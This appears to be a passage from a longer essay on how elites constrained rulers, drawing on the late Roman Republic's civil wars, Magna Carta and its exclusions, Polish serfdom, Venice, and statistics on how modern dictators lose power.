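The classic explanation of why the Senate lost control of its generals begins with Gaius Marius, who became consul in 107 BC. Roman soldiers were supposed to own some property, but Marius accepted volunteers who had none. They might serve abroad for years and have no farm to return to. The Senate offered them no regular pension, so they looked to their general for land, and he needed their support to get it for them.

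*Civil War and the Destruction of the Republic*, a textbook chapter, calls these forces "client armies". A client owed a richer man loyalty in return for help. Ronald Syme's *The Roman Revolution* (1939) likewise describes soldiers from Italy's poorest classes and generals who could raise armies with their own resources. Brunt's *The army and the land in the Roman revolution* (1962) puts more weight on land than on personal loyalty. Most recruits came from the countryside, and senators repeatedly failed to give them the farms they wanted, so the soldiers had little reason to defend the Senate.

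### The officers left and the soldiers stayed

In 88 BC the consul Sulla was about to lead an army against Mithridates, a rich king in what is now northern Turkey. Marius wanted the command. His ally Publius Sulpicius, a tribune, used armed supporters to drive the consuls from the forum and passed a law that gave the command to Marius.

Sulla went to his army near Capua and told the soldiers how Marius and Sulpicius had treated him. According to Appian, the soldiers were looking forward to plunder in the east and feared that Marius would take other men instead. They told Sulla to lead them to Rome, and he set out with six legions. All but one of his senior officers left him because they would not lead an army against their own country.

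In Myerson's model, a ruler whose captains desert has nobody to fight for him. Almost all of Sulla's officers deserted, but it made no difference because his soldiers stayed. The officers came from families whose careers depended on other senators' good opinion, while ordinary soldiers had no such careers to lose and wanted the rewards of a campaign in Asia.

The other checks failed too. The second consul, Quintus Pompeius, could have opposed Sulla but joined him because Sulpicius's men had killed Pompeius's son. Three sets of envoys asked Sulla why he was marching on his country. Plutarch's *Life of Sulla, 9* adds that a deputation told him the Senate had voted to restore all his rights. Sulla agreed to halt, then sent troops to seize a city gate. Marius had only a hastily armed force in the city and fled after a battle in the streets.

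Sulla then sent his army back to Capua and went on governing as consul. He had the voters agree that no bill could come before them until the Senate had considered it. He seems to have wanted a stronger Senate, but he had shown later generals that they could use an army to overrule it.

### What a recall needs

Another army soon refused a change of commander. The consul Quintus Pompeius received command of the troops in Italy, then led by Gnaeus Pompeius Strabo. Strabo welcomed him to the camp and stepped aside. A day or so later, soldiers crowded round the consul as if to listen to him and killed him. Strabo said he was shocked and resumed command.

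Recalling a general works only if his soldiers accept the new commander. If they refuse, the senators need a second army to enforce the order, and they depend on the general who leads it. Elites cannot check one of their own when he commands a force that no shared body can recall, even if almost everyone in that body wants him gone.

In 87 BC the Senate dismissed another consul, Lucius Cornelius Cinna, for stirring up violence in Rome. He went to the army at Capua, laid down his symbols of office and wept. He told the soldiers that the people had given him his authority and the Senate had taken it away without their consent. The army backed him, and he and Marius captured the city. While Sulla was still in Greece, the Senate tried to make peace with him and offered him security. Appian reports that Sulla replied that with a devoted army he could protect the senators better than they could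 protect him.

Sulla landed in Italy in 83 BC, won the civil war that followed and became dictator, an old emergency office previously limited to six months. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and he gave his veterans land confiscated from Italian towns. He also tried to stop anyone from copying him by making it treason for a governor to lead an army out of his province without permission. He retired around 79 BC.

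The senators soon had to enforce the new rules against a rebel, Marcus Aemilius Lepidus, who marched on Rome in 77 BC. One of their generals was Strabo's son Pompey, who had raised three legions for Sulla in his early twenties without holding any office. After Lepidus lost, Pompey kept his troops near the city until the Senate gave him a command in Spain. In 70 BC he became consul without having held any of the lower offices.

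### The first pact

Pompey sometimes used his army against the Senate, but he sent it home when he returned from the east in 62 BC. It was the strongest army in the Roman world, and many people had expected him to seize power as Sulla had. He then asked for land for his men and approval of the treaties he had made, but his rivals in the Senate blocked both for more than two years. They were enforcing the old check on men who grew too important, but Pompey learned that he would get more from other powerful men than from the Senate.

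Around 60 BC, Pompey made a private agreement with Marcus Crassus, one of the richest men in Rome, and Julius Caesar, who was about to become consul. Historians call the three men the First Triumvirate. The table compares it with the Second Triumvirate, which Caesar's heir Octavian joined in 43 BC.

| Pact | Member | What he gained | How it ended for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pompey | Land for his veterans, approval of his treaties, later the command of Spain | Lost to Caesar; murdered in Egypt, 48 BC |
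| First | Crassus | Cheaper contracts for tax collectors he backed, later the command of Syria | Died fighting the Parthians, 53 BC |
| First | Caesar | The command of Gaul, renewed for five more years | Won the civil war; murdered, 44 BC |
| Second | Antony | Most of Gaul, later the eastern provinces | Lost to Octavian; killed himself, 30 BC |
| Second | Lepidus, son of the rebel of 77 BC | Spain and southern Gaul, later Africa | His army deserted to Octavian, 36 BC |
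| Second | Octavian | Africa, Sicily and Sardinia, later most of the west | Became sole ruler |

As consul in 59 BC, Caesar carried out the first bargain. His colleague, Marcus Bibulus, tried to stop the land law, and a crowd broke his symbols of office and tipped dung over him. Bibulus spent most of the year at home, announcing bad omens that should have made voting illegal, but the voting went on. Crassus's friends had bid too much for the right to collect taxes in Asia, and Caesar cut a third off what they owed the treasury. The bargain also took away other senators' say over the main commands and brought the people of Gaul eight years of war.

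The pact nearly ended in 56 BC, when Lucius Domitius Ahenobarbus stood for consul and promised to oppose Caesar. According to Syme, whose account Santangelo summarises in *The Crisis of the Roman Republic*, Pompey seemed briefly inclined to support Ahenobarbus. Pompey had grown jealous of Caesar, and the other senators could have won him over, but Caesar and Crassus offered him more. The three men renewed the pact, and Pompey and Crassus became consuls again after their supporters drove Ahenobarbus away from the election by force.

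Crassus's death left Pompey and Caesar as an unsafe pair, as in the purge model. Caesar's daughter, who was married to Pompey, had died the year before, and Pompey drew closer to the senators who wanted Caesar gone.

### Caesar refuses to disarm alone

Caesar's enemies planned to prosecute him when he gave up Gaul, and some historians think he went to war mainly to avoid a trial. Others doubt that a conviction was likely. The threat of prosecution was an old check on commanders who had to come home unarmed, but if Caesar did fear a trial, it gave him a reason to keep his ten legions.

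According to Appian, Caesar proposed that he and Pompey should either both keep their armies or both give them up. On 1 December 50 BC the senators voted by 370 to 22 that both men should disarm. But one of the consuls ended the meeting, went to Pompey with a few allies and asked him to defend Rome against Caesar, and Pompey agreed.

The vote shows that agreement among the senators was no longer enough to restrain the generals. The senators had identified the danger and nearly all of them wanted the same remedy, a level of agreement the English barons lacked for most of the thirteenth century. But they had no troops of their own, and neither general would disarm first. In January 49 BC the Senate ordered Caesar alone to give up his army, and he crossed the Rubicon, the river that marked the border of Italy.

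In 88 BC nearly all of Sulla's officers refused to march on Rome, but in 49 BC Titus Labienus was the only senior officer known to have left Caesar. Caesar had made many of his men rich in Gaul, and by then an officer who left him for the Senate was only choosing another general, Pompey.

Caesar won the civil war and became dictator for life. About sixty senators joined a plot against him and stabbed him to death on 15 March 44 BC. The killing was the simplest kind of elite check on a ruler, but the plotters had no army in Italy and had made no plan for Caesar's soldiers.

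### An army raised by a private citizen

Octavian, Caesar's great-nephew and adopted son, was nineteen and held no office. He offered each of Caesar's veterans who joined him 500 denarii, more than two years' pay. Mark Antony, the consul, offered his own troops 100. Octavian's agents spread handbills through Antony's camp about Antony's stinginess and cruelty. Appian writes that when Antony tried to find the agents, he suspected his soldiers of hiding them. Two of Antony's legions went over to Octavian.

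The Senate needed troops against Antony, so it gave Octavian a lawful command over his illegal army. He helped to defeat Antony in April 43 BC, but both consuls died in the campaign. The senators thought they no longer needed Octavian, so they put someone else in charge of the war. They also tried to deal directly with his soldiers and to cut the bonuses the Senate had promised them. In August Octavian marched on Rome with eight legions, and the troops defending the city joined him. He became consul at nineteen.

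Octavian had also been writing to other generals who had served Caesar. Appian says he warned Lepidus and Asinius Pollio that Caesar's old supporters would fall one by one if they let Antony be destroyed. In the purge model, this fear keeps a group together. In November Octavian, Antony and Lepidus agreed to share power, and a law gave them nearly unlimited authority for five years.

The three men conceded much more to one another than the allies of 59 BC had, each letting the others kill some of his own friends and relations. According to ancient figures, they condemned about 300 senators and 2,000 other wealthy men. Among them was the orator Cicero, who had persuaded the Senate to back Octavian. The three needed money for their armies, so being rich was itself dangerous. They also promised their soldiers the land of eighteen Italian towns.

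Antony, Octavian and Lepidus remained allies while Caesar's killers and then Pompey's son Sextus still had forces to fight them. After Sextus's defeat in 36 BC, Lepidus tried to claim Sicily, but his soldiers deserted him when Octavian walked into his camp. That again left two men, Octavian and Antony. In 32 BC both consuls supported Antony, so Octavian brought soldiers and friends with hidden daggers to the Senate. Cassius Dio, in *Roman History, 50*, records that nobody dared to answer Octavian's speech. Octavian defeated Antony at Actium the next year.

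### Did Marius create client armies?

Closer study has contradicted much of the classic account. The historian Bret Devereaux argues in *The Marian Reforms Weren't a Thing* (ACOUP, 2023) that Marius made no general reform of recruitment. Scipio Africanus had taken volunteers in 205 BC, when the Senate would not let him conscript, and Scipio Aemilianus did the same in 134 BC. The next army Marius commanded consisted of ordinary conscripts. The Romans were still conscripting in the 50s BC, and soldiers had received a share of the loot as far back as good records go.

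Many of the men who followed Sulla in 88 BC were probably conscripts with some property. That weakens the idea that a new class of paupers destroyed the Republic. It weakens Brunt's argument less, since a man with a tiny farm could also want a bigger one.

Robert Morstein-Marx, writing in 2011 about Sulla's and Cinna's appeals to their armies, objects to treating the soldiers as mere dependants. They were citizens and voters, and both times an elected consul told them that his enemies had robbed him of an office the people had given him. Sulla had a reasonable case, because Sulpicius had passed his law with armed men in the forum. *The emergence of the Roman politically interventionist legion in 88 BC*, a thesis from the Australian National University, combines these explanations, finding that confusion about who lawfully represented the state, years of political violence and hope of profit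 helped to persuade the army.

No one can say how much each motive counted. Appian wrote about two centuries later, and his claim that the soldiers were thinking of plunder may be a guess. But Cinna's speech, which Appian also reports, would have been a strange appeal to men who cared only about money.

Soldiers also turned on their generals too often to have been loyal clients. Cinna's men killed him in 84 BC when he tried to ship them across the Adriatic to fight Sulla. Caesar faced two mutinies during the civil war. In 40 BC Antony's and Octavian's armies refused to fight each other and pushed the two men into a new agreement. Soldiers followed a commander as long as he could pay them or persuade them that he was in the right.

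Only the part of the "client army" thesis about rewards survives. A soldier's best hope of land or a large bonus was his general's success, and the Senate had no regular reward scheme to compete with that. This made it easier for a general to keep an army after his lawful command ended, whether or not his men were poor.

### Was the Republic already failing?

Erich Gruen argued in 1974 that the Republic was still functioning well into the 50s BC and that the civil war of 49 destroyed it. Christian Meier had described a "crisis without alternative", in which competition among nobles and the rise of a few overly powerful men were wrecking the system, but nobody could imagine another. Santangelo notes that Gruen's critics accused him of leaving out the forces that drove the senators from power.

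Gruen has a good case about the years between Sulla and Caesar. Armies seized Rome in 88, 87, 82, 49 and 43 BC, so more than thirty years passed between the third seizure and the fourth. During that time, Pompey disbanded the army that could have made him master of the city. The claim in the thesis on 88 BC that later military intervention was all but inevitable is hard to reconcile with such a long gap.

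Elections and courts could work normally throughout that time even though the Senate had not recovered the power to recall a general. Pompey disbanded his army in 62 BC by his own choice. The system was viable as long as the men with the largest armies preferred to live within it. In 50 BC the Senate voted 370 to 22 that Caesar and Pompey should both give up their commands, but it could not make them do so.

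Augustus, as Octavian called himself from 27 BC, eventually fixed the soldiers' length of service and the reward for completing it. In AD 6 he set up a treasury to pay veterans, gave it 170 million sesterces of his own and funded it with a 5% tax on inheritances, which rich Romans resented. The Senate could have created a similar treasury a century earlier, but the senator who proposed it would have won the soldiers' gratitude, so his rivals had good reason to stop him.

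## Whom did these limits protect, and how far did they depend on ordinary people?

Augustus, who could not rule without Roman soldiers, finally gave them a reliable reward. Most people had less bargaining power, and the limits that elites imposed on rulers often did little for them. Magna Carta left out about half the people of England, and the Polish nobles who limited their kings' power also restricted their serfs' freedom.

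### Free men and villeins

Magna Carta's promise of lawful judgment before imprisonment or loss of land covered only free men. This excluded villeins, unfree peasants whom the law tied to a lord, usually from birth. Carpenter estimates in *What did Magna Carta mean to the English in 1215?* (2015) that villeins made up perhaps half of a population of about three million. Bailey gives a similar share of country people in about 1300 in *The Decline of Serfdom and its Historical Significance* (2014).

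Clause 40 of Magna Carta promised justice to everyone, but the law kept villeins out of the king's courts in disputes over their land and the work they owed. One clause limited the fines villeins might have to pay. Carpenter's *Magna Carta 1215* (2018) describes how the negotiators at Runnymede reworded it to cover only fines imposed by the king, which left lords free to fine their own villeins as they liked. Villeins did benefit from the clauses that restrained sheriffs and other royal officials.

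Free people did not share equally in the charter either.

| Group | What it gained in 1215 | What it did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Barons and bishops | A personal summons to the assembly that had to approve taxes | – |
| Knights | Elected knights would sit with the king's judges and investigate his local officials | Representatives in that assembly |
| London | Confirmation of its old liberties | A say over tallage, a tax the king took from towns at will |
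| Widows | The right to refuse a new husband | Any role in juries or the assembly |
| Villeins | Limits on the king's fines | Protection from their own lords |

The rebels had promised London that the king would need the kingdom's consent to take tallage, but they dropped this promise at Runnymede. Carpenter suggests that barons who took tallage from their own towns did not want to risk that income.

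### A lord's duty to his own tenants

Clause 60 of Magna Carta required everyone in the kingdom to treat their own men as the king had promised to treat his. According to the Magna Carta Project, the barons probably accepted it to keep the support of their tenants, who had suffered from John's demands because lords passed the cost on to them. In 1207 a Norfolk landowner, Robert Mortimer, sued twelve tenants for a contribution to his military expenses. They replied that they owed such payments only to ransom him, knight his eldest son or marry off his eldest daughter. A year later Mortimer paid the king for the right to collect a contribution. The tenants' leader later joined the revolt against John.

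The charter of 1215 stopped the king from authorising payments like Mortimer's, but every later version left that rule out. Clause 60 survived but had no means of enforcement. The committee of twenty-five could punish the king and his officials, but nothing required it to correct a baron. Its members included Roger Bigod, earl of Norfolk, who a few years earlier had given a widow custody of her young son and then let others persuade him to transfer custody to them.

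In practice, only the king could make a baron obey clause 60. According to the Magna Carta Project, kings were the ones who mostly appealed to the clause after 1215, to remind barons of their duties to their tenants. A tenant with a harsh lord therefore needed a king strong enough to overrule that lord, but the rest of the charter was meant to restrain the king.

### A tax in exchange for an expulsion

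England's Jews had their own royal charter, which John confirmed in 1201. It let them live and travel freely in the kingdom and hold land from the king, but they depended on him to honour it. The University of Oxford's *Why were the Jews expelled from England in 1290?* explains that the law treated them as the king's servants, and that kings protected them but also took large sums from them. To pay the king, Jewish lenders often sold the debts that Christians owed them. The buyers then pressed the borrowers for the money, and indebted knights blamed the lenders.

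By 1290 Edward I owed his Italian bankers about £110,000 and needed Parliament to grant him a tax. On 18 July, while Parliament was meeting, he ordered all Jews to leave England. Parliament granted £116,000, the largest single tax of the Middle Ages. Katznelson (2005), in *To Give Counsel and to Consent*, estimates that two to three thousand people were expelled, from a Jewish population that had peaked at five thousand. The National Archives' *Jews in England 1290* says Edward agreed to the expulsion in exchange for the tax.

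Accounts differ on who demanded the expulsion of the Jews in return for the tax. Leeson and Suarez say it was the barons. The Manchester Historian's *The Edict of Expulsion*, a much slighter source, says that the knights demanded it, while the barons settled for two laws protecting their property. The knights' debts make this second account more likely. In either case, English elites used Parliament's control over taxes, their best check on the king, to help get a minority expelled.

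Leeson and Suarez see the bargain as a sign that Magna Carta was working, because Edward had to ask for consent. They think the Jewish charter failed because it benefited only one small group, so nobody else had a reason to rebel when the king broke it.

### Free nobles and unfree peasants

Eastern European lords had once competed for peasants. According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, settlers who came from the west in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries received more freedom than most peasants in north-western Europe had, because nobody would have come otherwise. Many local Slavic and Baltic peasants were already unfree.

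Poland's nobles, about a tenth of the population, later used their power over the king to bind peasants to their estates. In 1496 King John Albert wanted their support for a war and agreed that only one peasant a year could leave each village. In 1518 Sigismund I stopped hearing peasants' complaints against their lords on private estates. Two years later the Sejm set a minimum of one day's unpaid work a week for each full peasant holding. By the late sixteenth century two or three days were common, and in the eighteenth some holdings owed five or six. A family could send a son or a hired man to do the work but still had to feed him.

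Russian peasants lost the right to leave their lords under tsars whom no parliament restrained, so serfdom did not require a weak king. But limits on the Polish king took power from the one person above the lords who might have helped the peasants. In Galicia, Austria's share of the first partition, Emperor Joseph II limited labour dues to three days a week in 1786. He wanted healthy taxpayers and recruits, and he did not need a parliament of landowners to agree.

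Much earlier, in 1202, the Corts, Catalonia's parliament, had given lords a similar freedom when it confirmed that they could mistreat their peasants and seize their goods without answering to the king. Peasants bound to the land later fought for the Crown in a civil war against many of the nobles and towns. In 1486 King Ferdinand let them buy their freedom at a fixed price.

### The subjects of two republics

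After Venice closed membership in its Great Council, nobles made up only about one in twenty of the city's people. Families of established citizens could hold posts in state offices but could not vote for the doge. Venice's overseas subjects had even less say, including the Venetians who had settled on Crete and owed military service for their land.

In August 1363 the Senate ordered these colonists to pay for repairs to the harbour at Candia, the island's capital. The colonists, some of whom belonged to the noble families that had spent centuries restraining the doge, thought Venice should pay, since its merchants used the harbour. They locked up the governor, replaced the flag of Saint Mark with that of Saint Titus, a local saint, and eased the restrictions on Greek priests because they needed Greek support. Venice hired an army and recaptured Candia the next year, though Greek rebels fought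 on in the countryside.

The Roman Republic's limits on its officials mainly protected Roman citizens. They did not protect slaves, who by modern estimates made up between a sixth and more than a third of Italy's people. Provincials could accuse a former governor of extortion, but they had to find a Roman willing to take their case, and Romans judged it. In 70 BC Cicero made his name by prosecuting Gaius Verres for plundering Sicily and driving him into exile. Rivalry among ambitious Romans helped the Sicilians, but it could also hurt provincials. Publius Rutilius Rufus had protected the people of Asia from Roman tax collectors, and in 92 BC a jury drawn from the tax collectors' own class convicted him of extortion. He retired to Asia, where the people he had been convicted of robbing welcomed him.

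### Help that elites could not do without

Small groups restrained these rulers, but they all needed help from others. English barons, for example, could not fill an army by themselves. Their first demands in 1215 offered little to knights, but Carpenter finds that the knights who joined the rebellion changed its programme.

The barons' capture of London forced John to negotiate, and their committee of twenty-five included the city's mayor. London sided with the rebels again in the 1260s. Koyama finds that its leading men leaned towards Henry III but most citizens supported reform. Londoners suffered heavy casualties fighting for Simon de Montfort at Lewes. The parliament Montfort called in 1265 was the first to include representatives of both the counties and the towns.

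Venice's fleet gave ordinary sailors some power over the nobles. In 1379 the government jailed its admiral, Vettor Pisani, after a defeat. When the Genoese reached the edge of the lagoon, men refused to man the galleys without him, and the nobles released him. The nobles also relied on workers from the state shipyard to guard the palace while the Great Council met. These workers had secure jobs and ceremonial honours but no votes. In 1545 Venice began to use convicts, who could not refuse to serve, as rowers.

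Rome's Italian allies supplied at least half of its soldiers but could not vote in its elections. In 91 BC many of them revolted. Within two years Rome had offered citizenship to allies who stayed loyal and rebels who stopped fighting. Roman politicians needed voters as well as soldiers, because laws passed by the citizens gave Pompey and Caesar their great commands. In 58 BC a politician who wanted the votes of the city's poor made their monthly grain free.

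Workers had less success in Florence. In 1378 wool workers who had no guild seized the government and created one. Employers closed their workshops and held out until the workers ran out of money. Men from other guilds then turned on them, and the city abolished the new guild after about six weeks.

The phrase "without popular leverage" therefore doesn't quite fit any of these cases. In most of them, some ordinary people had a good deal of leverage because an elite needed help that they could refuse to give. English villeins, Polish serfs and Roman slaves also did essential work, but their masters could usually force them to.

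### Paying helpers with rights

Kings needed helpers too, particularly against their barons. *Feudalism, Collaboration and Path Dependence in England's Political Development* (Leon, 2018) uses this need to explain why rights began to spread in England. A king who faces a revolt recruits people from below the elite and rewards them with either wages or elite membership.

In Leon's model, an elite of *n* members, including the king, shares benefits worth *R*. Some benefits, such as land, shrink for each member as more people share them. Access to a court hardly shrinks at all. If *λ* is the fraction that members have to divide among themselves, each member receives

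(1 − *λ*)*R* + *λR*/*n*.

A larger elite can mount a larger revolt, so the king needs helpers in proportion to its size, *zn* of them. Hiring them at a wage *w* costs him *znw*. If he makes them members of the elite instead, he loses only the amount by which his own share falls, which is *zλR*/((1 + *z*)*n*). Membership is the cheaper reward when

*n*² > *λR*/((1 + *z*)*w*).

For example, suppose *R* is 100, members must divide half of it, each helper's wage is 1, and the king needs one helper for every two members. In an elite of 4, he needs 2 helpers. Paying them would cost him 2, while making them members would cost him about 4.2, so he pays wages. In an elite of 200, he needs 100 helpers. Paying them would cost him 100, while making them members would cost him less than 0.1, so he shares membership.

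Small elites therefore stay closed, and they shrink as the king expels members in peacetime. Large elites can grow, and each expansion makes the next one easier. Leon thinks the Norman Conquest of 1066 moved England from a shrinking elite to a growing one by replacing four great earls with about 200 barons. Henry I and Henry II then promoted "new men" to help them against rebels, and John granted Magna Carta partly to win allies. Normandy often had the same rulers, but its elite started smaller, with about forty great vassals, and Leon finds no sign that it grew.

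This comparison is weaker than it looks. Few Norman records survive, so growth there would be hard to detect. The English numbers also cover different ranks, since earls were only the top of the old elite. Before 1066 there were also several thousand lesser landowners, called thegns, most of whom lost their land. If thegns count as part of the elite, the Conquest made it smaller.

The new recruits were not from very low in society, either. Leon quotes the historian Christopher Brooke as saying that Henry I's new barons "were not yeomen or peasants", because they needed a knight's training. Magna Carta also fits the account awkwardly, since the barons forced it on the king. But Leon's basic point applies to the barons too, because they and John were competing for the same knights and townsmen, and both sides had to offer them something.

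### Did rights spread through general rules or through need?

The limits that elites placed on rulers could have come to protect other people in two ways. A rule that protects "any free man" covers far more people than the barons who demanded it, and others can later claim that it covers them too. Alternatively, elites may share protection only with people whose help they need. This difference matters most when a ruler and his rivals no longer need followers, as might happen if AI did the work and the fighting. Ordinary people could then keep protection that came from general rules, but they would probably lose protection that depended on their being needed, and people who had never been useful would not gain it.

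The timing of clause 60 suggests that the rebels accepted it because they needed their followers' support. Early in 1215, they based a draft of their demands on a charter that Henry I had granted in 1100. That charter required barons to pass on two of its concessions, on inheritance payments and widows, to their own men. The rebels left this requirement out of their draft, but by June, when they had many more followers to satisfy, they had accepted clause 60. The evidence is thin, since it rests mainly on what one draft omits, but it fits what happened afterwards. The ban on extra payments to lords did not return after the war, and in 1217 the charter gained a sentence protecting lords' own liberties. According to the Magna Carta Project, that sentence may have been meant to limit clause 60, though it could have had a broader purpose.

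Other rulers also granted more when they needed more support. Philip Augustus of France suppressed the self-governing commune of Étampes in 1199, but he granted 28 town charters between 1204 and 1214, when he was conquering English lands in France and preparing for a larger war. Many of the charters went to places he had just taken. After Hannibal destroyed a Roman army in 216 BC, Rome bought about 8,000 slaves to serve as soldiers, and it freed them two years later when they won a battle. In 1794 Tadeusz Kościuszko, who needed peasants to fight in Poland's uprising against Russia, declared serfs personally free and cut the heaviest labour dues by two days a week. Many landowners ignored him, and the uprising failed that autumn.

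People could also lose a right when their help was no longer needed. In AD 14 the emperor Tiberius moved the choice of magistrates from the citizens to the Senate. By then nobody needed the citizens' votes to win a major command, and the citizens did little more than grumble. The emperors kept supplying free grain, since a hungry crowd could still riot in the capital.

General rules did have some effect. Around 1300 the peasants of Bocking in Essex appealed to Magna Carta, although it had promised them very little. In 1354 Parliament extended the promise of lawful process from any "free man" to any man "of what estate or condition that he be". But serfdom declined in England mainly because the Black Death of 1348–49 had killed at least a third of the population. Parliament, full of landowners, passed laws to hold down wages and stop workers from leaving. These laws could not stop landlords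 from competing for tenants, and a serf could run away to a better offer.

Scarce labour can free workers, but the economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that it also gives landowners a reason to tie them down, and that the outcome depends on whether the government helps the landowners. Poland's nobles controlled the laws and the local courts, and were much more successful than English landlords at keeping their peasants from leaving.

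A stronger case for general rules came in 1772, when James Somerset, an enslaved man whose owner had brought him to London, asked an English court to free him from a ship bound for Jamaica. Somerset had no soldiers, votes or money to offer, though campaigners against slavery supported him. The judge, Lord Mansfield, ruled that English law gave the owner no power to take Somerset out of the country by force, and released him. The ruling did not apply in Jamaica, where planters held about 200,000 people in slavery and had an elected assembly that defended the planters' liberties against royal governors.

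## How often do insiders restrain modern dictators?

Jamaica's planters could defend their liberties through an assembly they elected. Most modern dictatorships also have an assembly, but it seldom gives anyone that kind of protection. According to Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020), dictators between 1946 and 2008 had a legislature 85% of the time, a ruling party 87% of the time and a constitution 93% of the time. These institutions were so common that their presence can't explain why only some dictators faced limits. The people around a dictator can, however, usually threaten to replace him.

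### How dictators lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 316 dictators who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional procedure. He could establish the cause in 303 cases.

| What ended the dictator's rule | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
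| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here are members of the dictator's inner circle, his government or his security forces. Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, even if no soldiers took part. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz use the word only when members of the armed forces overthrow the leader.

The percentages cover only forced exits, so they don't mean that insiders removed two thirds of all dictators. The line between forced and constitutional exits is also unclear. Svolik leaves out leaders who lost a vote in a ruling body, but he includes Nikita Khrushchev, whose departure the Soviet Central Committee formally approved.

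The table probably understates what ordinary people contributed. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989 because crowds turned on him and the army stopped shooting at them. In other countries, officers may have moved against a leader because they feared a revolt. Insiders usually took the final step in removing a leader, but some might not have dared to without unrest in the streets.

### Removing a dictator and binding one

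In 1987 Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had doctors declare President Habib Bourguiba unfit to govern and took his place. Ben Ali abolished the presidency for life and accepted a limit of three terms. In 2002 he had that limit removed, and stayed in office until an uprising drove him out in 2011. Bourguiba's removal is one of Svolik's 205 cases, but it left no one better able to restrain Ben Ali.

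Chile came closer to binding a dictator. General Augusto Pinochet governed with a junta of service commanders, who had to agree unanimously to new laws. The political scientist Robert Barros argued in 2002 that this rule, and later the constitution of 1980, placed real limits on him. The constitution required a plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should stay for another eight years, and he lost. That night, before the government admitted the defeat, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that Pinochet had lost. He and the other commanders then refused to give Pinochet emergency powers, and Pinochet left the presidency in 1990. The commanders held him to a written rule, but after millions of Chileans had voted against him.

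The number of coups doesn't measure how well elites restrain rulers, because elites don't need to carry out a threat of removal that works perfectly. From 1934 to 2000, every Mexican president from the ruling party left after one six-year term, and none lost office in a coup. They obeyed a limit that other party leaders wanted to keep because it gave them a chance at the presidency. No coup has removed a member of North Korea's Kim family either, but the Kims had eliminated anyone who could impose a limit.

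Geddes and colleagues include some of the checks that are missing from Svolik's table. They find that in about half of the cases where a dictator lost office, the regime survived and someone from within it took over. Only about a quarter of these replacements came through coups. Most of the rest followed deaths, decisions by the ruling party, or term limits that insiders enforced.

### Small steps and uncertain evidence

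Few dictators start out strong enough to rule alone. In Svolik's account, a new dictator needs allies but wants to take power from them. He has good reason to fear leaving office, since Geddes and colleagues report that a fifth of dictators are in jail or dead within a year of losing power, and another fifth flee abroad. His allies can rebel, but they can't be sure what he is doing or whether a rebellion would succeed. Meng reports that 236 coups against dictatorships succeeded and 235 failed between 1950 and 2014.

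A dictator can exploit his allies' doubts by taking power in small steps, as an invented example shows. Suppose the allies' positions are worth 100 to them and a coup initially has an 80% chance of success. A successful coup would restore everything they had, and a failed one would leave them with nothing. Each step, such as replacing a general who is friendly to them, takes 5 from the allies and lowers a coup's chance of success by 5 percentage points. If the dictator is determined to take all he can, they will end up with only 20.

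If his allies knew this, they would rebel at once. But he may have dismissed the general for incompetence and have no further plans. The allies would then be risking everything over a loss of 5. The table shows how sure they must be that he will continue before a coup is worth the risk.

| Steps so far | What the allies still have | Chance that a coup succeeds | How sure they must be |
|---|---|---|---|
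| 1 | 95 | 75% | 27% |
| 4 | 80 | 60% | 33% |
| 8 | 60 | 40% | 50% |
| 12 | 40 | 20% | A coup is no longer worth it |

With each step the ruler takes, his allies have more evidence of his intentions, but they also need more evidence before they act. They hesitate even longer because they can wait and learn more.

Svolik calls a dictatorship *contested* while the allies can still threaten the leader and *established* once they can't. He expects established autocracy to be rare, because each step toward it might provoke a rebellion. Leaders who reach it tend to lose power for reasons unrelated to their allies. Stalin died of a stroke, and a foreign invasion ended Saddam Hussein's rule.

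Svolik thinks that councils with regular meetings and clear rules can help a dictator's allies, since everyone notices when he cancels a meeting or packs a committee. Like the public rule in Weingast's game, the councils' rules help the allies agree that he has gone too far, but they don't give the allies any soldiers to use against him.

### Allies who distrust each other

Islam Karimov became the Communist leader of Uzbekistan in 1989 with the support of powerful regional clans, whose leaders thought he would be their puppet. Geddes and colleagues describe how he escaped their control. In 1991 he banned the Communist Party, through which the clans had shared out jobs. He then abolished the vice-presidency, which his most dangerous rival held, and arrested some of the rival's allies. The other clans did nothing, because they distrusted one another more than they distrusted him and none had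 its own militia.

In 1998 Karimov dismissed Ismoil Jurabekov, the most powerful clan leader. A few months later somebody tried to assassinate Karimov, whose government seems to have suspected Jurabekov's clan. Karimov then gave Jurabekov his job back. The clan had shown that it could be dangerous, but this protected only its own share. Karimov dismissed Jurabekov for good in 2004 and ruled until he died in 2016.

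This resembles Myerson's ruler who deals with each captain alone. Geddes and colleagues add that when allies compete, the dictator can give each of them less for his support. An ally who can't replace the dictator must accept what he is offered or be excluded, which may mean prison, so he will settle for very little.

They argue that a ruling group is safer if it was already united and disciplined before it took power. Officers can threaten a military dictator because many of them command troops. But they can bargain with him only if their juniors obey them, because otherwise they can't promise that he will be safe if he shares power. The group also needs to keep the security police and senior appointments out of the dictator's personal control.

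Geddes and colleagues collected data on about 200 dictatorships since the Second World War. They scored each leader every year on eight signs of personal control, such as whether he chose the party's executive committee or promoted officers for loyalty. They report that groups with internal factions before the seizure of power were more likely to end up ruled by one man. Because the factions were measured beforehand, his rule can't have caused them. But many of these groups were new parties and armies in newly independent countries, where weak courts and civil services may also have helped one man take control.

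Gaining personal control early seems to help a dictator stay in office. Among the first leaders of these regimes, those in the top third for personal control in their first three years lasted 14.7 years on average, compared with 7.8 for those in the bottom third. Weak rivals may explain some of that gap, since they make it easier both to gain control and to stay in office.

### Which leaders accept limits?

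Meng argues that institutions restrain a dictator only by strengthening his potential challengers. A vice-president with his own staff, budget and followers, for example, is someone other insiders can rally around. If this is right, a dictator accepts such a rival only when he is too weak to survive without the support that doing so brings.

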